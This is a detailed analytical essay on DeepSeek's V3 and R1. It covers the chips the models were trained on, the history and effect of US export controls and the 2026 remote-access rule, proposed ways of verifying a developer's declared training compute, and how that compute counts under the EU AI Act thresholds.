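The A100s are the least controversial of DeepSeek's chips. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, wrote that Liang Wenfeng began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and that people who knew him saw it as an odd hobby. CTV News reported that DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. The Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves had already mentioned DeepSeek's reserve of 10,000 A100s in July 2024, in its introduction to an interview with Liang. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race* has an annotated English version.

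DeepSeek had much less time to buy H800s lawfully, because High-Flyer spun it off in May 2023, five months before the ban on the chip. Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the ban, and Nvidia described them as lawfully acquired, but neither gave a delivery date. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, more than a year after the ban, so buyers in China also had plenty of time to find H800s through unofficial channels.

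### The evidence for undeclared chips

Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s probably began as a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis about Hopper chips of all kinds. ChinaTalk gave Patel's best guess of 50,000 "Hopper GPUs" in the introduction to its version of the Liang interview, published in November 2024, two months before Wang spoke to CNBC. Lambert and Amodei also took their counts from Patel or his firm, so several reports of 50,000 chips that appear separate have the same origin. SemiAnalysis's own count of H100s was a fifth of Wang's.

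In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would end up with servers that then went to Malaysia. Press reports linked the case to DeepSeek, but the charges were about the alleged false statements. A separate inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. Both cases make it more plausible that banned chips were smuggled to China through the region, but neither has produced public evidence about the chips used to train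 V3 or R1.

The allegation that matters most for V3 and R1 came from American officials, who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. According to CTV News, they added that the chips were procured after the controls began. If so, the procurement was probably unlawful. But the officials gave no number, date or documents, and "access" could also mean renting chips abroad, which was a different legal matter. Nvidia denied that DeepSeek had used H100s. It knows its own sales but not necessarily what resellers did afterwards, and it had a commercial interest in showing that its customers obeyed the rules.

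Allegations since then have mostly concerned later models. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips dismantled overseas and brought into China. The Straits Times recounts the report and Nvidia's reply that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond. V3 and R1 had come out almost a year earlier, so the report has no direct bearing on what they cost or which chips trained them.

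The American accusation in early 2026 that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips was about V4. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that American officials had made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, saying it had bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds. In both cases, DePue's analysis of the weights later supported the claim that Blackwell chips were used, but did not show where the chips were.

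Liang may have come close to admitting that DeepSeek had acquired chips in breach of export controls. In the leaked transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors, he says that larger Chinese internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. But this is weak evidence, because it depends on the single word "noncompliant" in a transcript produced by speech-recognition software.

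The numbers in the transcript, if they are right, support the same conclusion. Most of the roughly 20,000 H-series equivalents that Liang described had arrived in the spring of 2026, when no H-series chip could lawfully enter China without a license. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of an H100, so the whole allocation would equal about 8,000 H100s. The rest of the spring arrivals could be licensed H200s or chips that DeepSeek should not have been able to get. None of this applies to late 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3.

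### Had the controls failed?

Many people concluded in January 2025 that export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had needed so little computing. A good version of this argument is that V3's final run took 2,048 chips, and a determined buyer could probably get that many past almost any ban. The first rule also did very little to hinder DeepSeek. It slowed the links between chips, but DeepSeek's engineers designed their software to hide most of the delay.

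Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 also supports the argument. At the speed of V3's pre-training, 10,000 H800s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven months, which is more computation than most of those models took. That is slow and would leave no chips for experiments or customers, but it means the number of chips SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek already had in 2025 was not hopelessly small, even by 2026 standards.

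Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known critic of the controls, makes a different argument against them. According to The Straits Times, he has warned that they encourage China to develop chips that could compete with Nvidia's. His argument assumes that Chinese companies badly want chips they can't get, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek barely needed them. Huang also has an interest in selling more chips.

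Amodei gave the best reply to the idea that cheaper training makes chips less important. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same amount or more on a better model instead of buying fewer chips, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. American companies could also copy DeepSeek's methods and run them on far more chips, so those methods wouldn't close the gap. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips, and thought it would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. In his view, the controls were meant to keep China from getting chips on that scale, rather than to block a few tens of thousands.

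### Had they taken effect yet?

SemiAnalysis attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to the timing of the rules, writing that "the lag in export controls is the key." Each rule stopped only future purchases. In the transcript, Liang writes off Nvidia chips over five years, so an H800 bought in the summer of 2023 would stay useful until 2028.

Amodei accepted most of this. He wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, and guessed that its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major ones had. He also thought the mixture of chips showed that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. This is only partly convincing, because the ban on H100s did little to limit DeepSeek while it could buy H800s. The H20s are better evidence, since 30,000 of them do only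 about as much training arithmetic as 4,500 H800s.

Amodei's account also depends on DeepSeek having had 50,000 chips. If Liang's far lower figure is right, DeepSeek was much further behind its American rivals in chips than Amodei thought.

### Or were they already holding DeepSeek back?

In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This was five months before V3, when DeepSeek had no famous cost figure to defend and, by his account, no plans to raise money. The interview is therefore better evidence that chip scarcity was limiting DeepSeek than anything he told investors in 2026.

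In the same interview, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. He said DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources. If so, the shortage was one reason for the efficiency that made V3 famous.

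Amodei disagreed, writing that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated. He may be right about much of V3's design, since every developer wants to spend less per token, and American companies were building mixture-of-experts models even though they had no shortage of H100s. But DeepSeek's work on traffic between chips looks at least partly like a response to its hardware, because the main weakness of the chip it trained on was slow links to other chips.

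### What evidence separates these accounts

V3's reported training cost doesn't show how many other chips the company had, because the final run would have taken the same GPU-hours whether DeepSeek had 50,000 of them or none.

Purchase records would best show whether the export controls came too late or were evaded, which the fingerprint in V3's weights can't show. Invoices dated before October 2023 would show that DeepSeek bought its H800s lawfully and that the rule came too late. Records of H100s arriving in 2024 would show that somebody evaded controls already in force, which would call for better enforcement rather than a stricter rule.

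To judge whether a chip shortage held DeepSeek back, an outsider would need to know what the company wanted to do but couldn't, for example from its internal queue for chips or a list of postponed experiments. The little public evidence suggests that the shortage did not affect V3 much, since 10,000 H800s could have supplied far more computing than its final training run needed. The shortage seems to have done more harm later. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next generation of models, and that the company still served most of its tokens on Western hardware.

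The gap between Chinese and American models is another test of whether a small amount of computing is enough. If it were, companies with few chips should be able to keep up as the leading models improve. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In the 2026 transcript, as summarized by 凤凰网科技, Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States and said it was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power. The two estimates fit Amodei's prediction that the controls would widen the difference in hardware with the next generation of clusters, but they come from different people, both of whom had reasons to stress the gap. An AFP article in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), describes the opposite trend, with Chinese laboratories creeping ever closer to their American rivals.

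Chinese companies' efforts to get chips may be more informative than either estimate. DePue found Blackwell patterns in the newest models of four Chinese developers. If small numbers of older chips were enough, a company would have little reason to accept the cost and legal risk of starting to train its newest model on Blackwell.

The timing of the rules is probably the best explanation for V3 and R1, if DeepSeek bought its H800s before the ban. Chip scarcity explains more about the models that followed. The claim that less computing sufficed is partly right, because no export control could have reliably kept a capable company from training a model of V3's size, and DeepSeek's publications have made such training even harder to prevent.

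### H200 sales and offshore renting

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In 2026 it began to allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the government now licenses a better chip than the H100s it accused DeepSeek of holding. According to The Straits Times, American conditions have complicated the approvals, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to let companies buy H200s while China's own chip industry is growing.

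Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A data center in Malaysia could therefore comply fully with the controls while renting its chips to a customer in Shenzhen. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot AI had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

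Renting probably played little part in V3. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers, and DeepSeek's researchers described the V3 cluster as their own. Renting matters a great deal for later models, because a Blackwell pattern in the weights could come from lawfully rented chips.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies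 to other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that a data center already has and later switches to such customers.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H800 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

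12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit. R1's 512 chips would have been about two thirds of it, so the rule would not have stopped anyone from renting enough computing power for R1's reinforcement learning. A company could also have trained V3 within the limit by renting 760 chips for about five months. But the newest models are far larger. By Nvidia's specifications, the limit corresponds to only about 330 B200s, while Unemployment Labs estimated that Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips.

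The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network, so splitting a large run between sites would not easily avoid the limit. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster warns that the Commerce Department made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals had been lawful, so the legal status of past training runs abroad may still be in dispute.

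The rule came days after Huang left Nvidia over his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The board reinstated him after 11 days. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on his later testimony to Congress, put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Amodei had argued that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but that even $10 billion is hard to hide. If the commentary's figure is right, he was too optimistic about enforcement. But at $30,000 each, $10 billion would buy about 330,000 chips, well short of the millions he was worried about.

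Early reports suggest that losing rented chips will hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has already missed its planned date for a new model. One of the newspaper's sources blamed that delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. These anonymous accounts come from the rule's first week, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese developers no longer need many advanced chips.

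Domestic chips can't yet make up the shortfall. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, but Liang told investors that while the software for Chinese chips was fine, the factories couldn't make enough of them. Epoch AI also expects a shortage, estimating that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in a year, mainly because China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

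## What could DeepSeek have shown to prove its figures?

DeepSeek could have given good evidence for V3's token count by saving copies of the model during training and letting an auditor rerun short stretches between one copy and the next. Proving how much computing it did before the final run would have been much harder, because DeepSeek would have had to account for everything its chips did and convince outsiders that it had declared every chip.

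Each dispute about V3 and R1 calls for different evidence.

| Disputed point | What DeepSeek could hand over | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| V3's 14.8 trillion tokens | Saved copies of the model, with the data and code | Small amounts of undeclared data |
| V3's GPU-hours | Cluster logs, electricity records, a timed rerun | Idle or lost hours, if the logs are false |
| H800s or H100s | Purchase records, an inspection of the cluster | Whether the inspected chips did the training |
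| Distillation from OpenAI | Fine-tuning data, to compare with OpenAI's records | Use of OpenAI's models as graders |
| Computing before the final run | Records of all work on all its chips | Undeclared chips |

A data center's ordinary records would have been the easiest of these to provide. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests that regulators compare several estimates of the same run, based on chip usage, the model's design and the electricity consumed. An H800 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips would have used at most 1.9 million kilowatt-hours in V3's declared pre-training. An electricity bill would be useful because DeepSeek wouldn't have written it, though it would also cover other machines on the site.

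These comparisons are better at detecting mistakes than fraud. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could falsify the information it discloses, and that honest estimates from hardware and from design can differ by a factor of two. They also suggest asking cloud companies for billing data, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so there was no cloud company to ask.

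### Training transcripts

Repeating part of the training is a much stronger test. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, described the record a developer would need to keep, which they call a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint:

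error = distance between the two results / average distance the weights moved during the stretch

If the error is close to zero, the declared data and settings really do lead from one checkpoint to the next.

This test could expose an understated token count, which V3's weights and paper could not. Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens and listed only half of them. An auditor who repeated the training from any checkpoint to the next would use only half the original data and end up with different weights. If DeepSeek had instead trained on the undeclared half first and started the transcript from there, the first checkpoint would not have held random numbers. The auditor could also compare that checkpoint with the starting values that Will DePue's method reconstructs from V3's released weights.

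A forger might also join the beginning of one run to the end of another. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the text the model had supposedly just been trained on. To make forgery harder, they propose calculating the random seed from the training data. Changing a single character of the data then changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer has to set this up before training, so DeepSeek can't add it to V3 now.

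Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so Choi and colleagues devised a test that uses less compute for the parts of training that the auditor doesn't rerun. It relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. In their experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion, this effect was on average strongest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text. Checking 1 percent of the data this way would take about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any reruns.

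The low-compute test detects when a developer claims to have used data but skipped it. It doesn't detect undeclared data, which is what matters for DeepSeek's cost figure, because the auditor has no copy of that text to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more text to a single stretch of training. The low-compute test didn't detect the addition, but the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount, and a rerun of the stretch didn't match. Small additions to a few stretches could still go undetected, but they would barely affect the cost. Doubling V3's tokens would have affected nearly every stretch an auditor might pick.

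Rerunning a small part of V3's pre-training would have been affordable. One percent of it is 148 billion tokens, which would take about 26,600 GPU-hours at DeepSeek's reported speed, or 13 hours on the original 2,048 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $53,000. Storage would not have been a serious obstacle either. V3's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, though an auditor would also need the running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter.

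Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the auditor needs the training data, the checkpoints and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes of the data and weights (short codes that change if the file does) and supply the full files on a secure cluster during the audit. The same access would help with the distillation dispute, since OpenAI could search DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples for answers that OpenAI had sold.

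A transcript shows how much arithmetic the chips did, but not how long they took. To check the GPU-hours, the auditor would have to time a rerun on the original cluster and software, then scale the result up to the verified number of tokens. If the 1 percent stretch took about 13 hours, DeepSeek's figure would be hard to doubt. Only logs could show how many more hours went to crashes and waiting.

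The method doesn't cover R1's reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' defense against forgery needs the training data to exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the data during training. DeepSeek could have saved R1-Zero's answers and let an auditor repeat the updates that followed, but this wouldn't check the work of generating the answers, which probably took most of the GPU-hours.

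### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Even an honest rerun usually produces slightly different weights, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three numbers in a common 16-bit format: 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the sum should be −65,503, but the format can't store that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

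An auditor who repeated part of V3's training on Nvidia A100s would get slightly different numbers even if DeepSeek had been completely honest, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. When multiplying 16-bit matrices, an Nvidia Hopper chip adds 16 products to the running total in one step, while an A100, which belongs to the older Ampere generation, adds eight and then another eight. The differences in the results can build up over many steps, and in a mixture-of-experts model even a tiny one can cause a token to be sent to a different expert.

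Choi and colleagues deal with this by accepting a small error, which could let a developer hide a few documents. That would worry someone looking for deliberate sabotage, but it matters much less for checking DeepSeek's cost, because doubling the training data should change the weights far more than rounding does.

Exact matching may also become possible without the original chips. Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia chips round and add, then wrote software that reproduces their matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips to the last bit in 100,000 random tests on small matrices. The software covers Hopper chips and an 8-bit format, both of which DeepSeek used for V3. The developer doesn't have to change anything during training. But the software reproduces only single matrix multiplications, so it can't yet replay a step of V3's training, which also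 depended on how 2,048 chips combined their results.

### Two new methods and their distance from V3

In September 2026 two groups published ways to make training auditable from the start. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the developer's machines do most of the checking. For every update, software records short fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change the log later. It also repeats a random 1 percent of updates on the same machines. An outsider then needs to check only the log.

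Checking 1 percent is enough to catch any large lie. If each update has a 1 percent chance of a check, the chance of missing all of *k* false updates is:

0.99ᵏ

The chance of escaping detection is 37 percent with 100 false updates, but about 0.004 percent with 1,000. DeepSeek's published timings imply that V3's pre-training took roughly 236,000 updates. If DeepSeek had hidden a second batch of data in each of them, it would have had practically no chance of escaping detection.

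Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The same overhead on V3 would have added about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million. The extra memory might have been a bigger problem, since V3 seems to have only just fitted on its cluster.

The method's main weakness is that the checking software runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes a cryptographically secure link to that software, but the fast version they tested relies on scrambled code that they assume the developer can't alter. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their aims, but it is less convincing for a company with excellent engineers, full control of its hardware and a strong reason to cheat.

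Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn took a stricter approach in *Open-1B*. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about 28 days. They made every chip add numbers in a fixed order so that different hardware would give exactly the same result. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer, including a recent Mac, and check whether the result matches to the last bit. One person could hardly repeat the whole run, so the team wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

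Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard software, and chip utilization was only about 5 percent. With the same overhead, V3's pre-training would have taken about 13 million GPU-hours, occupied the cluster for nine months and cost about $27 million, four-fifths of it for the proof. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead, for example by calculating the hashes on the chips themselves.

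Both methods have been tested only on models much smaller than V3. V3 has about 330 times as many parameters as the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests and about 420 times as many as Open-1B, or about 18 and 23 times as many if only V3's active parameters are counted. Liu and Sharma used two chips for their largest model and Donaghy and colleagues used 48, while DeepSeek had to coordinate 2,048. Both groups also trained dense models, which have no separate experts. DeepSeek would have needed to record or fix the order of all the traffic between V3's experts, on a cluster where that traffic was already the main problem.

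Choi and colleagues' approach would probably have been enough for a dispute about cost. It needs no special arithmetic, and an auditor could have kept the rounding differences small by using the same type of chip as DeepSeek.

### Accounting for the rest of the work

Even a perfect transcript of V3's final training run would not show how much compute DeepSeek used on earlier experiments. A transcript follows one model from its random starting weights to the end of training, so it leaves out abandoned experiments. To put an upper bound on the earlier compute, an auditor has to examine how DeepSeek used its chips.

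*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, intended for governments that want to check that a rival isn't secretly training a large model. Inspectors count the chips and monitor them, for example with cameras. The owner records what every chip does, and the inspectors repeat some of the recorded work in a data center that both sides trust. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a secret training run.

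DeepSeek's register would have had to cover far more than V3. If the company had 10,000 H800s, as SemiAnalysis believed, V3's final run would account for only about 3 percent of a year's GPU-hours. DeepSeek would have had to explain the rest, including the computing for High-Flyer's trading, which the fund would be unlikely to want inspectors to rerun. An auditor would also have had to decide which experiments belonged to V3. DeepSeek developed compressed attention for V2 and used it again in V3, so there is no single correct way to divide its cost between the two models.

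Compute accounting works only if the owner declares every chip. The most serious allegation about DeepSeek's hardware was that it had undeclared chips, and a complete register of 10,000 H800s would not show whether there were also H100s in another building. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards. They think physical inspections could begin immediately but most other methods need years of development. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who had worked on V3 could have given useful evidence about the experiments and the chips without any new technology.

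Another possibility is to build the record-keeping into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Whenever the chip passes on a result, the second processor attaches a signed receipt for the arithmetic that produced it. Adding up the receipts from the random starting weights onward gives the total compute for the finished model. A company could prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. It could also combine the receipts from all its chips to show what the chips had not been used for.

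No H800 has such a processor, so this could not have helped with V3. The proposal also has unsolved problems that would have mattered in DeepSeek's case. The same result may feed into several later ones, and a poorly designed system would count it more than once. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a developer could bring in outside computation disguised as training data. Text written by another model fits that description, so receipts for V3's final run could have been accurate and still left out the computation done by an early R1-type model or by GPT-4o.

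Hardware records would also exceed a developer's honest figures whenever the chips calculate something twice. To work out how each parameter should change, training software needs many intermediate results from the prediction step. Keeping them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. If the software recalculates everything, the chips do about 8 FLOP per active parameter and token instead of 6. For V3, the hardware would then record 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an auditor who expected 3.3 × 10²⁴ might suspect that DeepSeek had used a third more training data than it declared. DeepSeek's technical report describes recalculating only a few parts that take little computation, so the real difference should be much smaller. Repeating training steps after a crash would also raise the recorded total.

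### Would the missing computing have changed V3's legal status?

Governments have started using training compute to decide which models need closer supervision, so a false figure can now have legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is treated as a potential systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. V3 was released before these duties took effect in August 2025, but it is a good test of how the rule works. It was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in US state laws.

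The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts towards the EU total. Computing that contributed to the model's capabilities generally counts, with several exceptions.

| Computing behind V3 | Counts in the EU? | Rough size in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Context extension and post-training | Yes | 1.5 × 10²³ |
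| Generating private training examples, including rejected ones | Yes | 10²¹ to 10²³ |
| Training the models that wrote those examples | No | Unknown |
| Exploratory experiments | No | 7 × 10²⁴ to 13 × 10²⁴ |
| Recalculating results to save memory | No | Up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

The range for training examples is based on a model of V3's size writing all 1.5 million of V3's fine-tuning examples at 8,000 tokens each, which is almost certainly an overestimate. The low figure is for one attempt per example, and the high figure is for a hundred. The European Commission counts rejected attempts because the developer needed them to find the good ones. Even a hundred attempts per example would add only about 1 percent of the threshold.

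Under the same rule, if DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o by privately collecting its answers, the compute OpenAI used to generate those answers would count towards V3's total, although DeepSeek had no way to measure it. The compute used to train GPT-4o would not count, nor would the compute used to generate any ChatGPT answers that DeepSeek found on public web pages.

The Commission doesn't count experiments whose only benefit was what people learned from them. It doesn't specifically mention a failed full-size run, but the same reasoning should apply if the engineers kept only the lessons. If they reused the failed model's weights, the computing used to produce them would count. Erben and colleagues had also recommended ignoring abandoned branches of development, which they compared to the general progress of the field.

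This exception could determine whether V3 reaches the threshold, even with no change in DeepSeek's declared figures. The table's figure for experiments uses Nathan Lambert's guess that they took two to four times the computing in DeepSeek's report. If the EU counted them, V3's total would be roughly 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at or above the threshold.

Under the actual rules, V3 would have needed another 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the threshold, or slightly less counting context extension and post-training. Among the items that count, only pre-training could plausibly have included that much undisclosed compute. DeepSeek would have had to train on about 45 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, which at its declared speed would have taken 8.1 million GPU-hours, or about 165 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek says V3's data ended in July 2024, less than 165 days before the release, so it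 would probably also have needed a larger cluster.

Ordinary measurement error could not close that gap. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, and different ways of counting V3's attention change the total by only about 26 percent. The Commission also counts every operation equally whatever its number format, so using 8-bit arithmetic would not lower DeepSeek's total. But outsiders could not have detected a deliberate understatement of about threefold from V3's benchmark scores. A regulator who suspected one would have needed a transcript or reliable records from the cluster.

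There is much less doubt that V3 fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach it, DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 450 trillion tokens, which would have taken 81 million GPU-hours, or four and a half years on the declared cluster.
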